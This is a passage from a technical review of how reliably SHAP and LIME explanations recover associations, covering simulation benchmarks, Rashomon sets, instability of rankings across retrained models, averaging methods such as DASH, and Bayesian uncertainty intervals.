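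Of the four settings, correlation between covariates lowered the scores most, because a model can use one correlated covariate in place of another. Squared terms and interactions lowered them less. Correlation had the largest effect even though at most one pair of covariates in each dataset was correlated. In medical records, most covariates are correlated with several others.

Several attempts to improve the explanations made little difference. Raising SHAP's background sample from 500 to 2,000 cases had no significant effect. Changing the step size in the direction score had little effect on SHAP, but LIME did worse with the largest steps, as expected of a local method.

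The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting results for averaging. According to the main text, averaging the explanations of the ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment, but according to the appendix, it made that alignment significantly worse. For LIME averaged over several random seeds, the main text reports improvements in both direction and strength, while the appendix reports that direction got worse. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the paper is not good evidence for or against averaging. According to both, averaging did not remove the long tails.

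### Can agreement between models serve as a warning?

A researcher with real data can't calculate either alignment score, because both require the true function. But anyone can train ten good models and check whether their explanations agree. Wang and colleagues measured agreement as the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings of each pair of models, and did the same for LIME. They also measured how often two models predicted the same outcome. They then calculated how strongly each kind of agreement was correlated with the alignment scores across datasets:

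| | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: agreement of rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP: agreement of predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME: agreement of rankings | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME: agreement of predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The correlation of 0.79 means that when the models' SHAP rankings agreed, they were usually close to the ranking from the true function. Agreement in predictions was almost useless for identifying accurate rankings, and neither kind of agreement was a good guide to the direction of the associations.

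Arithmetic explains part of the 0.79. If each model's ranking is the true ranking plus independent errors, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, any two rankings will have a correlation of about 0.81. More accurate rankings therefore agree more. This doesn't hold when the models share an error, for instance because they all lack the same covariate or learned from the same biased sample. Agreement also can't show that mean absolute SHAP is the right quantity.

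If ten equally accurate models rank a covariate anywhere from first to eleventh, a rank reported from only one of them reflects the choice of model as much as the data. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test with other methods.

### An interaction in simulated cohorts

The SHAP-based odds ratios for diet and death described earlier come from a paper that was mainly a simulation study. Orsini and colleagues simulated 1,000 cohorts of 47,770 people for each of three scenarios, with covariates distributed as in the real Swedish data. The true odds ratio for death with a healthy diet was 0.75 among men in every scenario and 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60 among women, so the protective association was always stronger in women.

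For each cohort, the study fitted a logistic regression with an interaction between diet and sex. It also fitted an XGBoost model and converted its SHAP values into odds ratios. It recorded how often each method correctly found that the association was stronger in women. For the logistic regression, it also tested whether the interaction differed significantly from zero.

| True odds ratios, men and women | Logistic: significant interaction | Logistic: correct sign | SHAP: correct sign | SHAP-based odds ratios expected from a perfect model |
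|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% | 0.74 and 0.71 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% | 0.72 and 0.67 |
| 0.75 and 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.71 and 0.64 |

SHAP did almost as well as logistic regression at finding the sign, even though the logistic model had exactly the form that generated the data, including the interaction between diet and sex. XGBoost had to learn that interaction from the data. Orsini and colleagues point out that a logistic regression without the interaction term would have missed it completely. This is an advantage of flexible models in real studies, where researchers don't know which interactions exist. But the researchers here still had to know which interaction to look for, since they computed the SHAP-based odds ratios for diet by sex and not for every pair of covariates.

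The sizes of the SHAP-based estimates were less reliable. The estimated difference between men and women tended to be smaller than in the logistic regression. This would happen even with a perfect model, as shown in the last column of the table, which applies the formula derived earlier for marginal SHAP. Orsini and colleagues found it difficult to assess the bias of these estimates because SHAP estimates a different quantity from the one in the simulation.

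The estimates were also far from normally distributed, even on the log scale. The usual 95% interval relies on an approximately normal distribution, so its coverage could be wrong here.

Orsini and colleagues conclude that SHAP is better able to detect an interaction when the interaction is larger. But the 28%, 83% and 100% come from the significance test in the logistic regression, and the paper has no such test for SHAP. The lack of a test matters most when there is no interaction, because the SHAP-based odds ratios for men and women will almost never be exactly equal, so one sex will nearly always appear to benefit more from a healthy diet. All three scenarios contain a real interaction, so the study doesn't show how often SHAP would suggest a convincing interaction where none exists.

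### Rules about the order of events

Both simulations so far use sums of terms. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, tested rules that depend on when events happen. They simulated 100,000 children from birth to age 16, based on a Danish cohort, with yearly counts of three kinds of adverse experience, called Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic. Twelve rules determined who became ill. One required at least one Loss event in the first two years of life, and another required a Dynamic event before the first Loss event.

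Six models were trained on each outcome: logistic regression, XGBoost and four neural networks. When the outcome followed a simple rule that added up Loss events and gave more weight to early ones, the SHAP plots correctly showed that only Loss mattered, that more Loss events meant higher risk, and that early events counted most.

The plots were less useful for rules about order. A beeswarm plot for one of these rules correctly placed Dynamic and Loss at the top for most models, but it didn't show that Dynamic had to come first. One attribution per covariate can't represent a rule about the order of two events, even if it is computed perfectly.

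SHAP can fail even when the model predicts the outcome almost perfectly. In the most complicated of the ordering rules, a child becomes ill if a Dynamic event comes before the first Loss event and there are no SES events. InceptionTime, one of the neural networks, predicted this outcome with an AUC that rounded to 100%. Yet for a child who became ill, SHAP gave every Dynamic event a negative value, as if these events had protected the child.

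For the true rule, the marginal SHAP value of an extra Dynamic event cannot be negative, because it can only make the first event earlier and so can never lower the risk. The negative values may have arisen because the network made wrong predictions for the artificial life histories that SHAP feeds it, because the software approximated the SHAP values badly, or because the software computed something closer to conditional SHAP. The network's predictions for the 20,000 children in the test set were excellent, so checking them would not have revealed any of these causes.

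A good AUC can be misleading when an outcome is rare. Logistic regression can't represent this rule, but its AUC was 0.94. Its average precision, a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily when few people are ill, was only 17%.

Coupland and colleagues judged the SHAP values by looking at plots, some of them for only one or two children. They show that SHAP can fail in this way but, like Wang and colleagues, do not report how often it does.

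### Benchmarks that require an unconditional association

An older benchmark had less favorable results. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each with 64 pixels as covariates. Some pixels contained a signal that differed between two classes. Others contained only a distracting pattern, which also covered some of the signal pixels. The pixels with only this pattern were suppressors, meaning that they were unrelated to the class on their own but useful for removing noise.

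The classifiers were linear, so they could represent the best possible rule, and with a strong signal they were almost always right. The benchmark measured whether each explanation method gave higher importance to the signal pixels than to the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, in a version that takes correlations into account, scored in the middle of the methods tested. Pattern, the covariance-based method described earlier, came close to 1.

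These results depend on the criterion discussed earlier, that only covariates with an unconditional association can count as important. A researcher interested in conditional associations would score much of the same output as correct. The low scores are also not evidence that either method misdescribed the model.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether information about the outcome has much effect on attributions. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was informative. In another, half of each had it, so it was uninformative. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was no longer associated with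 dogs.

The attributions barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. For Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, this explained only 2% of the variation in the importance given to the watermarked area, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 63%. Even networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it high importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow salience, or how much something stands out in the image.

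The choice of baseline may explain part of this result. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, giving dark pixels high numbers and bright pixels low ones, Gradient SHAP gave the bright watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures looked the same. This change would be expected if the software compared each image with a baseline of zeros, because the reversal moves bright pixels closer to zero. For tabular data, SHAP normally compares patients with other patients, which avoids this problem. The study did not test LIME, and it used no tabular data, so it provides little evidence about SHAP plots of medical records.

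### Known causal effects

The most demanding standard is the causal effect. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, introduced a neural network trained on simulated tables to estimate how much changing each covariate would change the outcome. To test it, they generated 500 new causal systems in each of eight settings and compared the known effects with the results of several methods, including SHAP values from boosted trees.

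The correlation between SHAP and the true causal effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The plain correlation between each covariate and the outcome tracked the true effects at least as well in all eight settings, ranging from 0.52 to 0.64. FADO reached 0.79 to 0.98, but the test systems came from the same families of simulations it had trained on.

Five small examples from the paper show where SHAP goes wrong. Each figure is an average over 50 simulated systems:

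| How the covariate is related to the outcome | True causal effect | Plain correlation | Linear regression on all covariates | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome directly | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| Another covariate causes both | 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| It causes the outcome only through another covariate | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| The outcome causes it | 0 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.52 |
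| It is a collider, caused by the outcome and another covariate | 0 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.53 |

The SHAP column is on a different scale from the others, so only its pattern is comparable. As with linear regression, the values are large in the first, fourth and fifth rows and close to zero in the other two. SHAP therefore detects conditional associations in these examples, and it fails as a measure of causal effects in the same three rows as regression. Another version of SHAP would probably not help, since Flaxman and colleagues found that three common versions gave similar results.

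They also used data from a real experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. They added a column that was the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked this column first, with a value of 3.67 against 0.13 for the next covariate, which is correct as a description of what predicts visits. The e-mail, which did increase visits, got 0.09, the same as a column of random numbers. FADO did no better, estimating a large effect for the copied outcome and almost none for the e-mail.

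### Why do the verdicts differ?

Haufe and colleagues' example of age and blood pressure, described earlier, shows how much depends on the standard. The disease is equally common at every age, but among patients with the same blood pressure the younger ones are at higher risk. Suppose that a SHAP plot gives age a large attribution, with lower values for older patients. The studies would score this plot differently:

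| Study | What counts as the truth | Score for the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The true function, with other covariates fixed | Right |
| Orsini and colleagues | The conditional odds ratio | Right direction |
| Wilming and colleagues | An unconditional association | Wrong |
| Flaxman and colleagues | The total causal effect | Wrong |

The studies' results are consistent. In simulations, SHAP recovers conditional associations fairly well but does much worse at recovering unconditional associations or causes. This is somewhat encouraging for researchers who want to estimate conditional associations, at least their direction. There is less evidence on LIME, and it is less favourable.

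The simulations also consistently show that accurate predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation. Wang and colleagues found incorrect rankings among their best models, and Coupland and colleagues found wrong signs in a network that made almost no prediction errors.

Associations are harder to recover in typical medical studies than in any of these tests. Orsini and colleagues based their simulation on a real cohort with 21,978 deaths, and Wang and colleagues used outcomes with almost no noise. The hip-surgery study described earlier had 31 readmissions among 720 patients. With so few events, a flexible classifier will usually approximate the regression function much less closely than in the simulations, and its SHAP values are likely to be less accurate.

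## Why do equally accurate models give different explanations?

When covariates are strongly correlated, many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different covariates. Training selects one of these models, partly by chance, and SHAP or LIME explains only that model. This is how the same covariate could rank first in one of Wang and colleagues' models and eleventh in another with similar accuracy.

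### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the good models at once. They call this collection the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. To define it, a researcher chooses a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The set is

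$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ E[L(f)]\le E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\},$$

where $L$ is a measure of prediction error, such as squared error.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of nearly the same thing. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.99, and the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise with variance 1. A model that moves some of the credit from $x_2$ to $x_1$ has the form $(1+a)x_1+(1-a)x_2$, and its expected squared error is

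$$1+2a^2(1-\rho)=1+0.02a^2.$$

| Model | Mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ | Mean absolute SHAP of $x_2$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ (the truth) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.005 |
| $2x_1$ | 1.60 | 0 | 1.020 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 1.60 | 1.020 |
| $3x_1-x_2$ | 2.39 | 0.80 | 1.080 |

Attributing the whole effect to one covariate raises the error by only 2%. A researcher would need about 800 test cases for that difference to typically reach two standard errors. The model $3x_1-x_2$ even gets the direction of $x_2$ wrong, yet its error is only 8% higher.

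With a tolerance of 0.02, the Rashomon set includes models that give all the credit to $x_1$, models that give it all to $x_2$, and every split in between. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.99, $a$ could range only from −0.14 to 0.14 at the same tolerance, and the two covariates would look about equally important in every model in the set.

When covariates are highly correlated but not identical, there is still one correct way to divide the association between them, and a large enough sample would reveal it. At a correlation of 0.99, however, few medical samples are large enough. If the covariates are exact copies, like those discussed earlier, no amount of data can determine the division.

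### How boosting picks a favourite

When two covariates carry almost the same information, tiny differences determine which one the first tree in a boosted model splits on. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that the covariate chosen first has a lasting advantage, because it still predicts the errors left for later trees slightly better than the other covariate does.

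They simulated 5,000 cases with 50 covariates in ten groups of five, and varied the correlation within the groups. They repeated each analysis 50 times on new data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting SHAP rankings:

| What SHAP explained | Stability at correlation 0 | Stability at correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 30 tuned XGBoost models | 0.972 | 0.952 |
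| One XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| The average over 30 models trained with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.980 |

The very large model was the least stable, as the theory predicts. But it was also less accurate than the others, and it was less stable even when the covariates were uncorrelated, so the comparison does not isolate the first-mover effect. A second experiment provides better evidence. As the number of trees grew, a single model increasingly concentrated importance on one covariate within a group of equally important ones, while averages of independently trained models with the same total number of trees did not.

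### The Attribution Impossibility

In a companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the same three researchers prove that no ranking of correlated covariates can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives covariate $j$ more importance than covariate $k$, the ranking places $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides between every two covariates, without ties. (The completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a different property, that the attributions add up.)

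The theorem assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property: for any two covariates $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, at least one model gives more importance to $j$ and at least one gives more to $k$. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ above $k$ for every model, so it is not faithful to any model that gives more importance to $k$.

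This is close to saying that no fixed ranking can agree with two models that disagree, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple. Its practical importance depends on whether good models disagree. By symmetry, they can when covariates $j$ and $k$ are interchangeable in the population. If a model favours $j$, swapping the two columns of its input gives a model that has the same expected error but favours $k$.

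A faithful ranking, as defined here, must also reflect differences of any size. If two covariates have importances of 0.800 and 0.801, it must rank the one with 0.801 higher. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two importances would become more similar as the training sample grew, but their order could still change with every new model. The order can therefore reverse often even when the importances vary little.

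### Which results need more assumptions?

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property, but the bounds on how unequally a model can treat interchangeable covariates need further axioms about how models behave. For boosted trees, one axiom is that a covariate's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and others specify how many splits the covariate chosen first receives. The Lean proof shows that the bound for boosted trees follows from these axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them.

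| Model | Importance of the favoured covariate divided by that of an interchangeable one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Axioms about importance and split counts |
| Lasso | Infinite | Assumes that it keeps exactly one covariate from each correlated group |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | Informal argument from the independence of the trees |

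The bound for boosted trees is too high in practice. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios of split counts ranged from 1.3 for trees of depth three to 2.5 for trees of depth ten. For trees with a single split, a corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha\approx 2/\pi$, fits much better. At the same correlation it gives 2.1, and the measured ratio was 2.0. The axiom of proportionality also holds only approximately. On breast-cancer data, the importance per split varied around its mean by about 35% for single-split trees and by 66% for trees of depth six.

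The paper's claim that the lasso's ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero is too strong. The lasso often drops one of two nearly identical covariates, but it can easily keep both when the correlation is moderate.

### When is the order a coin flip?

The flip rate of two covariates is the share of retrained models that reverse their usual order. Its maximum is 50%, and this applies only to interchangeable covariates. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average importances over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. If the differences are roughly normal, the flip rate is

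$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for $\Delta=0$, 31% when $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 16% when they are equal, and 2% when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$.

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when $\Delta$ was at least half of $\sigma$. For more evenly matched pairs, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the actual average was 18%.

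A high correlation alone therefore doesn't make a ranking unstable. In the breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order flipped 2% of the time. In data from a lending site, all three correlated pairs kept the same order in every model.

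It is less clear how much the true coefficients of two covariates must differ before the covariates stop switching order. In two of the paper's simulations, the correlation is 0.9 and the true coefficients differ by 0.2, but the flip rate is 48% in one and zero in the other. Neither has any flips when the coefficients differ by 1.

Explanations of single cases can also change with the model. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would receive a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

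### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of covariates with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. Instability was more common in datasets with at least 20 covariates (40 of 43) than in those with fewer (12 of 34).

A dataset counted toward the 68% if it had at least one unstable pair of covariates, even if both were near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more covariates have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets in which the "most important feature" changed, which the survey did not measure.

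The paper calls the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models detect a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But the figure could also be too high, because a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a dataset with hundreds of such pairs would probably count as unstable. The survey is good evidence that most datasets with many covariates contain some pair that a single model can't reliably rank. It does not show how often the main conclusions of a SHAP analysis would change.

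### Averaging over retrained models

The simplest remedy is to train the same kind of model many times with different random seeds and average the SHAP values. DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which Caraker and colleagues introduced in the first-mover paper, is a more elaborate version:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the covariates.
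2. Keep the models whose accuracy on validation data is close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 of these that differ as much as possible in which covariates they use.
4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each model on a separate set of cases, and average them case by case.
5. Measure how much each covariate's SHAP values vary between models, to show which parts of the ranking are unreliable.

Marginal SHAP is linear in the model, so if all the models use the same background sample, averaging their SHAP values gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their predictions. DASH estimates the importance of each covariate in that average model.

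*The Attribution Impossibility* defines DASH slightly differently, as the average of each model's mean absolute SHAP values, which can inflate importance. Suppose one model is $3x_1-x_2$ and another is $3x_2-x_1$. Averaging the signed SHAP values gives the explanation of $x_1+x_2$, with a correct importance of 0.80 for each covariate. Averaging the mean absolute values gives 1.60 for each, because opposite signs no longer cancel. For the same reason, a covariate unrelated to the outcome keeps a positive importance however many models the researcher averages.

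The number of models needed depends on how close two covariates are. Averaging $M$ independent models divides the standard deviation of the difference by $\sqrt M$, so the flip rate of the averages is $\Phi(-\sqrt M\,\Delta/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5% requires

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, $\Delta$ is only about 0.15 of $\sigma$, and the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25. That many brought the flip rate below 1% in one simulation, but perimeter and area still flipped 30% of the time. They report that the flips stopped at 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they probably had just one average of 50 to examine.

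For interchangeable covariates, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. The averaging method then reports a tie, so its ranking is not complete. The researcher divides the average difference in importance by its standard error over the $M$ models and declares a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie after five models may only mean that five were too few. Because all the models are trained on the same patients, a clear order after 500 models may reflect a small chance difference in that sample.

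Averaging made the largest difference on the breast-cancer data, where many covariates measure the size of the same nuclei. With the data fixed and only the seeds changing, stability was 0.38 for the best single model, 0.86 for averaging over seeds, and 0.93 for DASH. On a superconductor dataset, averaging the most accurate models without step 3 was slightly more stable than DASH (0.976 against 0.964). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging, which takes only a few lines of code.

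### The range over all good models

Averaging hides how much good models can disagree. Fisher and colleagues instead report the lowest and highest importance that a covariate has in any model in the Rashomon set. They measure importance by model reliance, a version of permutation importance that uses a ratio:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected error with the covariate scrambled}}{\text{expected error}}.$$

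A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the covariate, and a value of 2 means scrambling the covariate doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest value in the set.

In the example with two nearly identical covariates, the true model has a reliance of 3.0 on $x_1$. Among linear models within a tolerance of 0.02, reliance on $x_1$ ranges from 1.0 to 8.8, so $x_1$ could be useless or carry almost all the information. A tolerance of 0.005 narrows the range to 1.5–5.5. The method also works for groups of covariates. If the researcher scrambles $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, every model within the wider tolerance has a reliance between 8.3 and 9.4 on the pair. The pair clearly matters, but the data provide little information about how to divide the credit between the two covariates.

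A high lower limit means no model in the class can predict well without the covariate, and a low upper limit means models can predict well without it. Both conclusions hold whatever algorithm the researcher used to choose a model, but they depend on the class of models and on the tolerance, which has no obviously correct value. Scrambling also creates the impossible patients described earlier, although Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that measures only the information a covariate adds to the others.

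The range is not a confidence interval. It contains the true regression function's reliance on the covariate if at least one model in the set relies on it to the same degree. Even then, the researcher must estimate the range from a sample. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error but consider them too wide for practical use, so they use resampling in their applications.

Finding the range can also be hard. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models but say the problem is still open for neural networks. Software can list the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees, but *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) notes that ten covariates and a depth of four can produce more than a trillion trees. Its algorithm lists the best trees first, so a researcher can stop early.

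### Adding resampled data

The Rashomon set changes from sample to sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 cases. The number of good trees per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one covariate ranged from −0.10 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model relied on it.

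Their solution combines both sources of variation:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Find all the good models for that sample.
3. Calculate the share of these models in which the covariate's importance is at most $k$, for every value of $k$.
4. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

In symbols, with $\phi_j$ for the importance of covariate $j$ and $\mathcal R_b$ for the Rashomon set of bootstrap sample $b$,

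$$RID_j(k)=E_b\left[\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal R_b|}\right].$$

If a variable's importance is at most 0.1 in 80% of the good models for one sample and in 20% for another, the average over the two samples is 50%. The result is a distribution of importance, from which a researcher can calculate an average or a range. The importance measure can be SHAP, model reliance or any other score with a limited range.

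This distribution estimates how importance varies across good models and across datasets like the observed one. To connect it to the true regression function, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with almost the same error distribution as the true function also have almost the same importances. They show that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. But when covariates are highly correlated, the error distributions have to be very close for the importances to be similar. In the earlier example, a 2% increase in error was enough to take a covariate's importance from 0.80 to zero.

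The distribution also gives equal weight to every good model for a sample. If a class contains a thousand slightly different trees that use blood pressure and ten that use kidney function, blood pressure will dominate, which may reflect the number of ways to write a tree more than it reflects the patients.

| Method | What it varies | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, including DASH | Random seeds and model settings | Average importance over the models that this training procedure produces |
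| Model class reliance | All good models in a class | Lowest and highest importance compatible with good predictions |
| Rashomon Importance Distribution | All good models and resampled data | Distribution of importance over good models and similar datasets |

### Errors that all the models share

If every model's importance for a covariate is off by the same amount $b$, and the rest of the error is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of an average over $M$ models is

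$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

With $b=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the typical error falls from 0.22 with one model to 0.11 with 25, but only to 0.10 with a thousand. By then the ranking would look extremely stable, and almost all of its error would be the part the models share.

DASH can itself introduce an error that most of its models share. Suppose the outcome depends on one covariate, and another is only a noisy copy of it. Step 1 hides the original from at least half of the trees, and those trees will use the copy instead. Most models will then give the copy some credit, and averaging will preserve that credit. The first-mover paper's main simulations count this as success because they define the "true" importance as equal for every covariate in a correlated group. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy score measures agreement with this chosen division, and that other divisions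 are valid.

Other shared errors come from the data. A thousand models trained on the simulated hospital patients described earlier would all associate older age with a lower risk of kidney disease. Their agreement would make a reader who wanted the causal effect of age more confident in the wrong answer. Every model also has the same estimand, so the problems with rare covariates and suppressors remain.

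Averaging also leaves most of the sampling error. In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven random seeds and measured how much of the variation in SHAP importance came from each. For the best single model, the seeds accounted for 41% of the variation and the data for 38%. DASH reduced the variation from the seeds by 86% but the variation from the data by only 31%, so the data accounted for 74% of the remaining variation.

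## What uncertainty do the common intervals measure?

An interval around a SHAP value or LIME coefficient shows how much the number would vary if the researcher repeated some part of the analysis. Repeating only the explanation gives a much narrower interval than repeating the whole study with new patients. An interval's width therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which part the researcher repeated.

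### The sources of uncertainty

Suppose a researcher trains boosted trees on 700 patients and reports the mean absolute SHAP value of age. Six things can make this number differ from the importance of age in the true regression function:

- Random perturbations or coalitions: LIME draws artificial points at random, and KernelSHAP draws random subsets of the covariates, called coalitions. A second run on the same patient gives slightly different numbers.
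- The background sample: other background patients would give different SHAP values.
- The cases averaged over: an average over 200 test patients would be different for another 200.
- The training sample and the random seed: another 700 patients, or another seed, would produce another model.
- The choice of model class: a random forest might predict equally well but rely less on age.
- Systematic error in the fitted model: its settings may, for example, shrink every association towards zero, whatever the sample.

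Sampling error in the background data often matters little. In a logistic model without interactions, the SHAP value is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$. A background of 100 patients estimates the mean $\mu_j$ with a standard error of a tenth of the covariate's standard deviation, but this error shifts every patient's SHAP value by the same amount. It therefore cancels in the difference between two patients' SHAP values, which is the log odds ratio. With interactions, it doesn't cancel completely.

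The error from averaging over a limited number of cases is easy to calculate. If the absolute SHAP values for age have a standard deviation of 0.3 across patients, their average over 200 patients has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.02. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of explanations for electrocardiogram classifiers, reports intervals of this kind. It resamples the test recordings 1,000 times and recalculates the share of the explanations' total relevance that falls on marked parts of the heartbeat. These intervals show how much the result depends on the test recordings, but not how much it would change if the classifier were retrained.

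### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the regression inside LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian one. LIME's linear model rarely fits the classifier's predictions perfectly, and BayesLIME treats the misfit as random noise:

$$\hat f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

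Here $z$ is the row of ones and zeros for an artificial point, $\phi$ contains the coefficients, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the point's weight. Points with larger weights have less noise, so they influence the coefficients more.

A Bayesian regression starts from a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. BayesLIME's prior for the coefficients is a normal distribution around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and its prior for $\sigma^2$ contains almost no information. After the update, the coefficients have a distribution centred on

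$$\hat\phi=(Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1}Z^\top W\hat y,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the artificial points, $W$ contains their weights on its diagonal, and $\hat y$ contains the classifier's predictions. This is an ordinary weighted regression with a mild penalty, and it gives the same coefficients as LIME with that penalty. BayesLIME adds a 95% credible interval, which contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the prior and the noise model are right. BayesSHAP does the same with the Shapley weights.

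The interval describes uncertainty about the coefficient that LIME would find with an unlimited number of artificial points. Slack and colleagues prove that its width shrinks to zero as the number of points grows. The misfit $\sigma^2$ instead approaches a value that measures how badly a linear model describes the classifier near the patient. They report $\sigma^2$ separately to indicate how far to trust the explanation.

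Since the interval's width depends on how closely the linear surrogate fits the classifier, a nearly linear classifier trained on 50 patients can have a narrower interval than a complicated one trained on 50,000.

The interval is useful for deciding how many artificial points to draw. After $S$ points, the number still needed for a 95% interval of $\hat\phi_j\pm h$ is about

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2}-S,$$

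where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared misfit and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. (The paper calls $h$ the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width.) If the first 100 points give $s^2=0.02$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 146 more. The number can vary a lot between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the least demanding level of precision, and up to 20,000 at higher ones.

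Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 artificial points and checking how often they contained the "true" coefficient. Across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%. BayesSHAP's intervals were too narrow on both tabular datasets, containing the coefficient 87.9% of the time for criminal records and 89.6% for loan applications.

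However, the "true" coefficient in this test came from running the same method on the same classifier with 10,000 points. The test shows that BayesLIME predicts its own numerical error well but provides no evidence about the association between criminal history and rearrest.

### The variance of KernelSHAP

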